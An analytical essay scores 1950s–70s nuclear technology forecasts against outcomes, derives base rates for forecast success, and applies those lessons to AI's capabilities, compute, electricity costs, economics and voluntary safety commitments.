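In January 1956 Congress received the report of its Panel on Impact of Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy (1956). The nine members, led by the newspaper publisher Robert McKinney, had spent ten months on it, ordered 50 special studies and interviewed 327 experts. Because the report covers so many subjects, it offers a rare chance to assess one group's correct and incorrect forecasts together. The forecasts below are taken from Time's summary of the report.

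| Subject | Forecast in 1956 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Too heavy, at 45 tonnes | Right |
| Airliners | Too heavy once passengers have a shield | Right |
| Locomotives | No better than diesel | Right |
| Freighters and liners | Little prospect | Right |
| Tankers | Profitable; $3 billion of orders possible | Wrong; nobody built one |
| US nuclear capacity in 1960 | Less than 0.8 GW | Right; about 0.4 GW |
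| Cost | Could match conventional plants by 1965 | Right for quoted prices, at a loss to the manufacturers |
| US nuclear capacity in 1980 | Up to 135 GW, 20% of the total | Wrong; 51.8 GW, 9% of the total |
| Heat for industry | Perhaps 10% from nuclear energy by 1980 | Wrong; almost none |
| Food irradiation | A sizable industry in 5 to 20 years | Wrong |
| Uranium | Surplus possible if military demand fell | Right; the AEC was delaying purchases by the early 1960s |

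The panel did well when it could compare a particular machine with its rival. Its worst errors were in predicting how widely a technology would spread over decades. It expected total American generating capacity to be 675 GW in 1980, only 16 per cent above the actual figure of about 580 GW, but it overestimated the nuclear share by a factor of more than two.

Forecasts for food irradiation failed, although the physics was sound. Consumers and regulators were wary, and refrigerators already met most of the need for food preservation. A large market for cobalt-60 developed elsewhere, and gamma rays now sterilize around 40 per cent of the world's single-use medical devices.

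### Why nuclear merchant ships lost money

The panel based its argument about ships on how much time they spent at sea. A reactor saves oil only while the ship is moving, but the owner pays for the reactor every day. Freighters and liners stayed in port for long periods, whereas tankers left quickly.

A 20,000-horsepower steamship burned about 109 tonnes of oil a day, at around $20 a tonne in the 1960s. The rough calculation in the table assumes that the owner pays 10 per cent a year on the cost of the ship and nothing for nuclear fuel after the first load.

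| | Freighter | Tanker |
|---|---|---|
| Days at sea per year | 180 | 330 |
| Oil saved per year | $0.39 million | $0.72 million |
| Highest extra cost of a nuclear ship that the saving covers | $3.9 million | $7.2 million |

The panel was right that tankers were the better prospect, but they were still unprofitable. The reactor and first fuel load for the merchant ship *Savannah*, which had an engine of this power, cost about $28 million. That price would have had to fall by about three-quarters for a tanker to break even.

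The government chose to build a passenger and cargo ship instead of a tanker, the more promising kind of nuclear ship. According to Atomic Energy Commission minutes from January 1956, a proposal for a nuclear tanker would not go to Congress, and the only ship in the budget would be the President's. Eisenhower wanted a ship that could sail around the world to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy. In October he ordered one for about 100 passengers and 12,000 tons of cargo, calling it the "forerunner of atomic merchant and passenger fleets" (Eisenhower, 1956, *Statement by the President Concerning the First Nuclear-Powered Merchant Ship*). He expected such ships to spend less time in port because they would seldom refuel, but loading kept freighters in port far longer than refuelling did.

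The *Savannah* made its first voyages in 1962 and covered some 450,000 miles. The ship was a technical success, but it needed about $2 million a year more in subsidy than a comparable oil-burning ship, and the government retired it in the early 1970s. *International Control of the Safety of Nuclear-Powered Merchant Ships*, a law review article, had argued that nuclear ships would fulfil their promise only when they ran safely and economically on the world's trade routes. The *Savannah* failed that test, as did Germany's ore carrier *Otto Hahn*, whose owners later replaced its reactor with diesel engines.

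Scientists outside the shipping business had been more confident. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences thought in 1958 that merchant ships were almost certain to use nuclear engines extensively, according to the newspaper report *Radiation Dangers With Nuclear-Powered Ships*. The committee was studying the danger of radiation to the sea and fisheries, and had no special knowledge of freight costs. The marine engineering paper *Nuclear Power for Commercial Vessels*, from the same decade, was much more accurate. It predicted only one or two nuclear merchant ships within five years and said that they would not be competitive to build or run.

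### Rivals that kept improving

The Thomas group compared its reactor with the coal power of 1946, when American stations burned about 1.3 pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour. By 1960 they burned about 0.9 pounds, which at $7 a ton cut the cost of fuel from 0.45 to 0.31 cents per kilowatt-hour. A reactor that met the Thomas estimate exactly would therefore have been further behind coal in 1960 than in 1946.

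The 1956 panel avoided this mistake by comparing atomic locomotives with diesels, which were then replacing steam engines on American railways. An atomic locomotive would have looked more attractive beside a steam engine. The Lexington group had also avoided the mistake when it warned that missiles might overtake bombers.

*Report on Studies for Tanker Propulsion System* (Goodwin 1960) found that nuclear propulsion still cost more than oil but was approaching parity for large, fast ships on long routes. The largest tankers of the late 1950s carried around 100,000 tons, and by 1968 shipyards were delivering tankers that carried more than 300,000. Bigger ships burn less oil per ton of cargo, so the fuel savings from a reactor were shrinking as a share of transport costs. *Symposium on Nuclear Ships* (Higson 1971), a report on an international meeting in Hamburg, said that nobody there had presented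 a major technical advance or a new project.

Oil prices roughly quadrupled two years later. On the calculation above, a tanker could then have covered an extra cost of about $29 million, roughly what the *Savannah*'s reactor had cost. But reactors had also become more expensive by then. Shipowners soon had more tankers than they could fill, and they saved fuel by sailing more slowly.

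## What separated the failures, and what base rate do they give?

The most common way for a postwar nuclear forecast to fail was that the device worked but lost money, as nuclear merchant ships did. Of the ten main devices that forecasters promised, seven clearly worked, but by a fair count only two were in use on the promised scale by the promised date.

### The cases side by side

The first 15 rows of the table below are forecasts that an identifiable person, agency or industry made before 1973. The breeder reactor forecast comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. They suspected that fast breeders would get started in the mid-1970s and spread widely in the 1980s and 1990s, as Muehlhauser (2016) records in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

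Confidence in a verdict is high where a calculation or a clear record of costs settles it, and low where there were several obstacles and nobody ever removed one to see what would happen. The base rates exclude the last row, Soviet seismic sounding, because the programme was secret and so had no published forecast.

| Forecast | Did the device work? | Binding obstacle | Confidence | Earliest sign of the obstacle |
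|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car runs for a year on one pellet (Dietz, 1945) | No | Physical: weight of the shield | High | 1945, by calculation |
| A supersonic nuclear bomber in service in 1963 (Air Force, 1954) | No | Physical: fuel could not run hot enough | Medium | 1953–57, from work on materials |
| A subsonic nuclear aircraft flies by mid-1965 (General Electric plan, 1960) | Engine ran on the ground; aircraft never flew | Economic: missiles and refuelled bombers | Medium | 1948 as a warning, 1959 as a fact |
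| Explosives cut the cost of a canal by about 65 per cent (Vortman, 1964) | Made craters, but no canal | Several: shale, treaty, Panama's consent | Medium | 1963 for the treaty, 1968 for the shale |
| Explosives dig a harbour in Alaska (AEC, 1958) | Nobody tried it there | Acceptance: the village refused | Medium | When the village council voted |
| Explosives free gas from tight rock (AEC and gas companies, 1960s) | Yes | Several: public refusal, cost, tritium | Low | 1967–74, from the tests and protests |
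| Electricity too cheap to meter (Strauss, 1954) | Yes | Economic: fuel was a small part of the bill | High | 1954, by arithmetic |
| 40 GW of American nuclear capacity in 1980 (AEC, 1962) | Yes | None; the forecast came true | High | – |
| Power stations for $120–155 per kilowatt (utilities, 1965–68) | Yes | Several: changing rules, bigger reactors, disorder on site | Low | From 1967, during construction |
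| 825–1,500 GW of American nuclear capacity in 2000 (AEC, 1972) | Yes | Economic: slow demand and expensive plants | Medium | From 1974 |
| A nuclear submarine by January 1955 (Navy, 1950) | Yes | None; the forecast came true | High | – |
| Fleets of nuclear passenger and cargo ships (Eisenhower, 1956) | Yes | Economic: too little time at sea to save enough oil | High | 1956, by arithmetic |
| Small stations in remote regions by 1960 (Woodbury, 1955) | Yes | None; the forecast came true as worded | Medium | – |
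| A sizable food irradiation industry by 1961–76 (congressional panel, 1956) | Yes | Several: wary consumers and regulators, refrigerators | Low | 1956 for refrigerators |
| Breeder reactors spread widely in the 1980s and 1990s (Kahn and Wiener, 1967) | Yes | Economic: uranium stayed cheap | Medium | After 1974, when reactor orders fell |
| No published forecast: seismic sounding with nuclear explosions (Soviet Union) | Yes | Regulatory: the end of all nuclear testing | High | 1963, when a treaty first restricted such explosions |

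Twelve of the 15 forecasts failed. Five failed for economic reasons, two for physical reasons and one for lack of acceptance. The other four faced several obstacles, with no single binding one. Law contributed to the failure of the canal and to the rising cost of power stations, but it was not the binding obstacle in any of the twelve.

### What forecasters could have known

The evidence that engineers can calculate physical failures in advance is stronger than the evidence that economic and regulatory failures appear only after construction begins.

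All the physical obstacles were known before anybody built the full device, but only the problem with the car's shield could be found by calculation alone. Engineers had to test fuel to learn how hot it could run in a bomber, and drill to find the shale on Route 17.

Three of the five economic failures were also foreseeable. Critics could have rebutted Strauss's forecast with a household electricity bill, and the 1956 panel could have seen its mistake from the number of days freighters spend in port. The first American intercontinental missiles were in service before General Electric's last flight plan won approval. The other two failures became apparent much later. Demand for electricity slowed only after 1973, when dozens of reactors were under construction. The fall in reactor orders then helped keep uranium cheap, which removed the main reason for building breeders.

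Legal obstacles and public refusals appeared at every stage. The test ban treaty was already in force when Vortman estimated how much nuclear digging would save, and the safety rules for power stations changed while crews were pouring concrete. Residents of Point Hope objected before any digging began, Colorado voted after two nuclear explosions in the state, and Austria rejected a finished power station.

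When a forecaster could have noticed an obstacle therefore depended less on its type than on whether it rested on facts that already existed. The weight of lead, fuel's share of an electricity bill and the treaty's wording were available in the year of the forecast. Nobody could yet look up the growth of demand in the 1980s or the safety rules of 1975. In six of the twelve failures, at least one serious obstacle was visible when the forecast was made: the car, the subsonic aircraft, the canal, unmetered electricity, merchant ships and food irradiation.

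A reader in the 1950s might not have been able to pick out the failures by looking for objections, because some objections were wrong, such as the General Advisory Committee's worry that uranium would be expensive. Warnings are useful evidence only if someone also counts the ones that proved wrong, and nobody has done that for nuclear technology.

### Cases that resist sorting

An obstacle can be enough to kill a project even if removing it would not save the project. The canal is the clearest example. The shale eliminated most of the saving on Route 17, but even with firm rock, the treaty, the need for Panama's consent and the doubtful tolls would have remained as obstacles. The canal therefore has no binding obstacle by the strict definition.

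The nuclear supersonic bomber raises a similar doubt, because better fuel might not have saved it. Its fuel could not run hot enough, which certainly prevented the aircraft the Air Force had ordered. But in March 1961, the month he ended the nuclear aircraft programme, President Kennedy also cut the B-70, a supersonic bomber that burned ordinary fuel, to a few prototypes, partly because missiles could do its job. If missiles would have stopped the nuclear bomber too, the car is the only failure in the table for which physics was the sole obstacle that mattered.

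It is also unclear whether to count the two aircraft as one case or two, because they belonged to a single billion-dollar programme but only the subsonic version was probably achievable.

Cost overruns at power stations are hard to classify because their causes acted through each other. An analyst could defend recording the overruns as either a regulatory or an economic failure.

These disputes over why the forecasts failed affect which lessons apply to other technologies, but they hardly affect the base rate, which depends on whether the forecasts came true.

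### Two base rates

Four of the 15 forecasts concern ordinary power stations, two concern aircraft and two concern nuclear digging. If we count each technology once, there are ten cases: the ordinary power station, submarine, merchant ship, remote station, breeder, car, aircraft, nuclear digging, gas stimulation and food irradiation.

With so few cases, a raw percentage can mislead. Three failures in a row would suggest that success is impossible. A common correction, the rule of succession, goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If s of n cases succeeded, the estimated chance that the next one succeeds is

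(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no cases, the rule gives a probability of one half, and real cases gradually outweigh that starting point.

The first definition of success requires only that the device worked. The nuclear car failed to meet it. The aircraft and nuclear digging are doubtful cases. A reactor ran jet engines on the ground, but no nuclear-powered aircraft flew. Nuclear explosives made good craters, but nobody used them to dig a canal. Counting both as failures leaves seven successes out of ten, which gives a base rate of (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 67 per cent.

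Under the stricter definition, a device counts as a success only if people used it on the forecast scale by the forecast date. The submarine and the remote station qualify. The power station does not, because three of its four forecasts in the table were wrong. With two successes in ten, Laplace's rule of succession gives a base rate of (2 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 25 per cent.

| Definition of success | How the doubtful cases count | Successes out of 10 | Base rate |
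|---|---|---|---|
| The device worked | Aircraft and digging fail | 7 | 67% |
| The device worked | Aircraft and digging succeed | 9 | 83% |
| The device worked | Aircraft, digging and gas stimulation fail | 6 | 58% |
| In use as forecast | Submarine and remote station succeed | 2 | 25% |
| In use as forecast | Power station succeeds as well | 3 | 33% |
| In use as forecast | Only the power station succeeds | 1 | 17% |
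| In use as forecast | None succeeds | 0 | 8% |

Gas stimulation is a doubtful success under the looser definition because the gas was radioactive and no company ever sold it. Under the stricter definition, the submarine and the remote station succeed largely because their forecasts were so modest. The Navy aimed for one vessel, and Woodbury gave no number of stations. An analyst who wanted evidence of wide use would reject both, leaving only the power station, whose success depends on whether the AEC's 1962 or 1972 forecast is used.

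The rates also depend on which cases are included. The table leaves out medical isotopes because it contains no forecast of how widely hospitals would use them. Adding them as a successful eleventh case would raise the two main rates to 69 and 31 per cent.

The gap between the definitions remains under every recoding in the table. The lowest rate for devices that worked is 58 per cent, and the highest rate for devices in use as forecast is 33 per cent. People who agree on the facts can therefore quote success rates for technology forecasts that differ by a factor of two or more. Forecasters of artificial general intelligence have the same difficulty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that most of their methods predict when a capability will first appear, and fewer predict its deployment.

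All ten cases were chosen after their outcomes were known, which is a weakness. *Failures in technology forecasting?* (Aird, 2020) discusses biased samples of historical cases, with atomic energy among the examples. One remedy is to use lists written before the outcomes were known. Only one of the six uses of atomic energy on *Newsweek*'s 1945 list became an industry, so the rule gives (1 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 25 per cent. The 1956 panel made four forecasts of wide use, for tankers, power stations in 1980, industrial heat and food irradiation. All four failed, which gives (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 17 per cent.

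Both results lie within the range for devices in use as forecast. They help check the choice of cases but add little new evidence, because most items on the two lists are also among the ten.

### Why ten forecasts are not ten cases

The rule of succession assumes that cases are independent, but a single wrong assumption could make several nuclear forecasts fail. The AEC contributed to the forecasts for power stations, the canal, the harbour and gas stimulation, and it paid for half of the aircraft programme. Heavy shields ruled out the car and handicapped the aircraft. Slower growth in electricity demand after 1973 reduced orders for power stations, which in turn reduced the need for breeders.

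Statisticians express this loss of information as an effective number of cases. If every pair of n cases has the same correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Twelve forecasts about unrelated technologies count as twelve independent cases, but twelve forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 12 / 6.5, or fewer than two. Even a weak correlation of 0.11 would reduce the ten nuclear devices to about five cases.

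If the ten cases were independent, two successes would imply a 90 per cent probability that the true rate lies between about 8 and 47 per cent. If they count as only five independent cases, with one success, the estimate is slightly higher, at (1 + 1) / (5 + 2) or 29 per cent, because fewer cases shift the rule less from its starting point of one half. The 90 per cent range then widens to between 6 and 58 per cent.

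Nobody can measure the right correlation from one technology in one era, since that would require rerunning the postwar decades with a different AEC or oil price. It is probably well above 0.11, because many of the forecasts shared an author or a rival. Counting all 15 forecasts separately would give a rate of 24 per cent, almost the same as for the ten devices, but the larger sample would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

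The best way to learn more is to look at other technologies, and several researchers have scored large collections of old forecasts.

### One hundred forecasts from 1967

In their book, Kahn and Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel of eight people to judge these forecasts. The panelists had worked in a range of scientific fields, in industry and universities. Each rated the forecasts independently on a five-point scale, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for a baffling one. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

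About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The best rated included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The four worst were one forecast of nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power, two of human hibernation and one of cheap missile defence.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading of that remark but concludes that they were hugely overconfident. The pair offered a second list of less likely innovations at odds of up to five to one, which implies that they gave the items on the main list a more than 83 per cent chance.

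Others have scored the book differently. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, assessed the same hundred forecasts alone and judged that 49 per cent had clearly occurred and another 25 per cent were close. Counting the near misses would raise the rate to 74 per cent. So the scorer's leniency can change the rate here as much as recoding doubtful cases does for nuclear devices.

Accuracy also varied widely by subject. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend a visible trend.

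Nuclear power had no such trend in cost, so the AEC extrapolated the growth in reactor orders instead. But Albright's computing forecasts are not independent of each other either, because most of them depended on the falling cost of electronics. Their high score is therefore partly one success counted many times.

### Scoring the date as well as the event

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a stricter test in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful if the gap between the predicted year and the actual year was at most 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could miss by up to three years. The project checked 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

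About 38 or 39 per cent of the forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those that looked further ahead did. Methods that used numerical data best predicted when something would happen, while expert opinion best predicted whether it would. This matches the nuclear record, where many devices worked but most of the forecast dates and quantities were wrong.

The rule is strict for short-range forecasts. In 1947 the General Advisory Committee expected the first nuclear electricity within two or three years. It came after four, so the forecast fails under this rule, though most readers would call it a good one.

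Mullins, one of the four, later led a follow-up for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). It checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 well-known documents, using the same 30 per cent rule. The success rate was 37 per cent for technology forecasts and 31 per cent for energy forecasts. Only 16 per cent of the forecasts from a 1964 RAND Corporation expert study succeeded.

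Mullins also recorded whether an event ever happened, which allows a rough distinction between a device that works and one that arrives on time. Of the 423 forecasts left after removing extreme errors, 236 (56 per cent) came true at some point, but only 152 (36 per cent) did so within the allowed period.

Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36 per cent of the time, as often as the shorter ones, which seems to contradict the 14 per cent in the earlier study. The two studies used different documents and covered different subjects, and the scoring rule is also more lenient for distant dates. A thirty-year forecast can be nine years off and still count as a success. In Mullins's model, a random guess succeeds 12 per cent of the time at ten years and 32 per cent at thirty, so an equal score at longer range may reflect less skill.

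The report's claim that every forecasting method beats a random guess is also weaker than it sounds, because its statistical test could only detect methods that did worse than guessing. Expert forecasts scored 17 per cent, below the model's 21 per cent for a guess, but the difference was too small for the test to detect.

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, was disappointed by this kind of evidence. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he explains that old forecasts are often too vague to judge, rarely state a probability and seldom allow comparison with a simpler method. He finds the random-guess models in both studies unconvincing, and without a baseline, a high score may only mean that the forecasts were easy.

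One forecast that he considers precise enough to check is about nuclear power. In 1967 somebody predicted that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3.7 GW in 1970 to 370 GW in 2000. This must mean nuclear capacity, because the starting figure is so small. All of Western Europe had about 125 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000, so the prediction was about three times too high even for this larger area.

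### Military technology and working prototypes

The most favourable review is Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). It covers 81 statements about the technology of 2020, taken from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements, with at least four assessing each one. Most verdicts were true or false, but the judges could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76.

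A statement counted as fully true if a system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country. By that standard, the *Savannah* would be a success. Kott and Perconti defend the standard by arguing that adoption reflects market conditions as well as a technology's maturity. That is reasonable for a laboratory deciding what research to fund, but less helpful for predicting when a technology will change the economy, which depends in large part on market conditions.

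Statements about sensors, computing and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. The study's statistical tests suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, although they treat the statements as independent. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. Neither study could explain why.

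| Forecasts | Number | Test of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear devices | 10 | The device worked | 67% (58–83%) |
| Kott and Perconti, physical technology | 43 | A working system exists somewhere | 65% |
| Kott and Perconti, information technology | 38 | A working system exists somewhere | 87% |
| Albright, all fields | 100 | A panel judges that it came true by 2000 | About 45% |
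| Albright, computing and communication | Part of the 100 | A panel judges that it came true by 2000 | About 80% |
| Fye and colleagues, beyond ten years | Part of 310 | The event happens close to the forecast date | 14% |
| Mullins, technology | 128 | The event happens close to the forecast date | 37% |
| Mullins, energy | 32 | The event happens close to the forecast date | 31% |
| Nuclear devices | 10 | In use on the forecast scale by the forecast date | 25% (8–33%) |

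The nuclear rates look fairly ordinary beside those in other reviews of forecasts. Nuclear devices worked about as often as the physical systems that Kott and Perconti studied. The rate for use on the forecast scale lies between the 14 per cent that Fye and colleagues found and the 31 to 37 per cent that Mullins found for energy and technology. The agreement is only rough, because those two studies scored the timing of an event and did not always require wide use. The reviews also overlap, since Mullins included Kahn and Wiener's book.

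A forecaster who knew nothing else about a new physical technology could reasonably start with about a two in three chance that a promised device will work. If the promise is wide use by a date more than ten years away, a better starting point is between 15 and 35 per cent. The reviews give good reason to start higher for computing, at least where the forecast extends a trend in cost or performance that has already lasted for years.

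## Which of the obstacles that stopped nuclear technology does AI face?

AI already passes the looser of the two tests for nuclear devices, because the systems work. Physics, cost, law or public refusal could still keep them from spreading as widely as people now forecast. The two technologies differ most in how they reach their users. Every reactor takes years to build on its own site, whereas a company can copy a trained AI model in minutes. AI most resembles nuclear power in the data centres that train and run the models, which, like power stations, need land, permits, a grid connection and local acceptance.

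### What the systems can do

METR, a nonprofit, evaluates AI systems by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which a system should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours for tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 it was about an hour. Growth from 1 hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, or 17 months at that pace, which is consistent with the dates.

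The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Most of the human times for METR's new tasks are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

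Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on these kinds of tasks too. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

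AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, where answers are easiest to check. In May 2026 a general-purpose model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. OpenAI said this was the first time AI had solved, on its own, a prominent open problem central to a field. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later reported results from geometry to cryptography. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof exists in a form that a computer can check. The same month both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

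Everyday research inside the AI companies is messier. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set the priorities. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) covers OpenAI's November follow-up, in which agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps) finished 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours and failed 75 per cent of one group of difficult coding tasks. The 46 per cent success rate implies a 50 per cent horizon of somewhat less than three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure for the best public models.

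The gap is wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's chart. At 80 per cent success, the horizon was about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's, while the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

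Naam's comparison of levels is more convincing than his comparison of growth. The growth comparison covers only four months, and OpenAI reports that its researchers give agents increasingly complex work, which would hide some of the improvement. Some real tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But the warning about benchmarks is sound. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not have accelerated as much in work whose answers are harder to check.

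The closest nuclear parallel to AI is the aircraft engine. General Electric's reactors ran jet engines on the ground, but those tests could not show whether an engine could lift the weight of its own radiation shield. Benchmarks similarly leave doubt about whether AI can do ordinary work. The main difference is that AI is already doing ordinary work, though in shorter tasks, while no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power.

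AI may also be speeding up its own development by helping to design its successors, which reactors did not do. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

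### Chips and electricity

Nobody has found a physical limit on AI comparable to the weight of the radiation shielding a nuclear-powered car would need. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits human-level intelligence in a small, cool device, though this does not prove that today's methods will achieve it. The known limits are on how fast companies can obtain chips and power.

TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. New chip factories take years to build. The American reactor industry faced a similar bottleneck in pressure vessels until its suppliers expanded, and chip makers are expanding now.

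Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, and the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected about 945 for 2030. The increase equals the steady output of 60 large reactors, or about 10 GW a year worldwide over six years. The American nuclear industry alone added close to that much in 1985. Data centres can also run on gas, wind or solar power, so supplying this much electricity looks achievable, although companies have raised their spending plans since that projection.

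The price of electricity matters much less than the date it arrives. In 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $50 to $60 billion. If the owner writes off $50 billion over five years, that comes to $10 billion a year, while running at full power all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $700 million.

| Cost of a one-gigawatt data centre | Amount |
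|---|---|
| Buildings and chips, per year | $10 billion |
| Electricity, per year | $0.7 billion |
| Electricity as a share of the total | 6–7% |
| Buildings and chips, for one month of standing idle | $0.83 billion |

Free electricity would save a data centre's owner even less, proportionally, than free uranium would have saved a household. A month's delay in connecting a finished data centre to the grid costs more than a year's electricity. Delays were also expensive for nuclear utilities, which paid interest on unfinished plants.

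Data centres are quicker to build than reactors, however. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI fitted out a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 chips in 122 days. Most of a data centre's cost is factory-made equipment, which makes it more like a solar farm than a reactor, and solar farms had the smallest overruns of any kind of power plant.

### Cheap work and finished products

AI has far more users than any nuclear device ever had. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet reported more than a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app in October. AI has also become much cheaper to run, whereas costs rose over the reactor industry's comparable early period. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of running a model as capable as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November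 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a factor of nearly 300 in two years.

Total spending has nevertheless risen because users keep moving to harder tasks and larger models. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Spending that much is worthwhile only if the extra work produces something valuable, and the evidence on that is mixed.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. One explanation is that writing code is only part of producing software. If coding is a share s of the work and becomes k times as fast, output rises by a factor of

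1 / (1 − s + s / k)

With k at 2.8, a 30 per cent rise in releases implies that coding made up about 36 per cent of the work. Even instant, free code would then raise releases by only 56 per cent, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade customers to use it. The estimate is rough, since coding's share must have been larger if the typical rise in coding was smaller than 180 per cent, and some of the new code may have gone into internal tools that are never released.

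The same arithmetic kept nuclear electricity from becoming too cheap to meter, since fuel was an eighth of the household bill. Reactors could not take over the other work of supplying electricity, such as stringing wires and reading meters, but AI can take over some of the testing, design and selling as it improves. The share of the work that AI can speed up can therefore grow, though METR's results on judgement suggest that the remaining parts will be harder to automate than coding was.

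Companies have invested in AI ahead of this evidence. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend about $500 billion between them that year, much of it on data centres and chips. On 5 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record. Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

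A fall in share prices is poor evidence about whether a technology works, but it can make money harder to raise. In 1974, utilities ran short of money after ordering reactors for demand that never came, and AI companies could make the same mistake. Because chips go out of date in a few years, while a reactor can run for sixty, AI companies that overbuilt would lose their money sooner, but their spare capacity would not deter new orders for as long.

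Of the four obstacles, the economic one is the most likely to hold AI below its forecasts, because it was the most common reason that technically sound nuclear devices failed. The nuclear merchant ship and the breeder reactor each had a cheaper alternative that did the same job, whereas for much office work AI is itself the cheaper alternative.

### Laws and pledges

American nuclear law began with a government monopoly and then loosened. AI companies, by contrast, reached a billion users before Congress had passed any law on the safety of advanced models, and most current American rules for AI are voluntary commitments.

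The best-known accord is the one that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Formally named the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, it sets out a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed that by 31 December each will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, with minimum standards for those controls due by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

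In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. One is whether an auditor can publish what a company wants to hide, a question that METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic illustrates.

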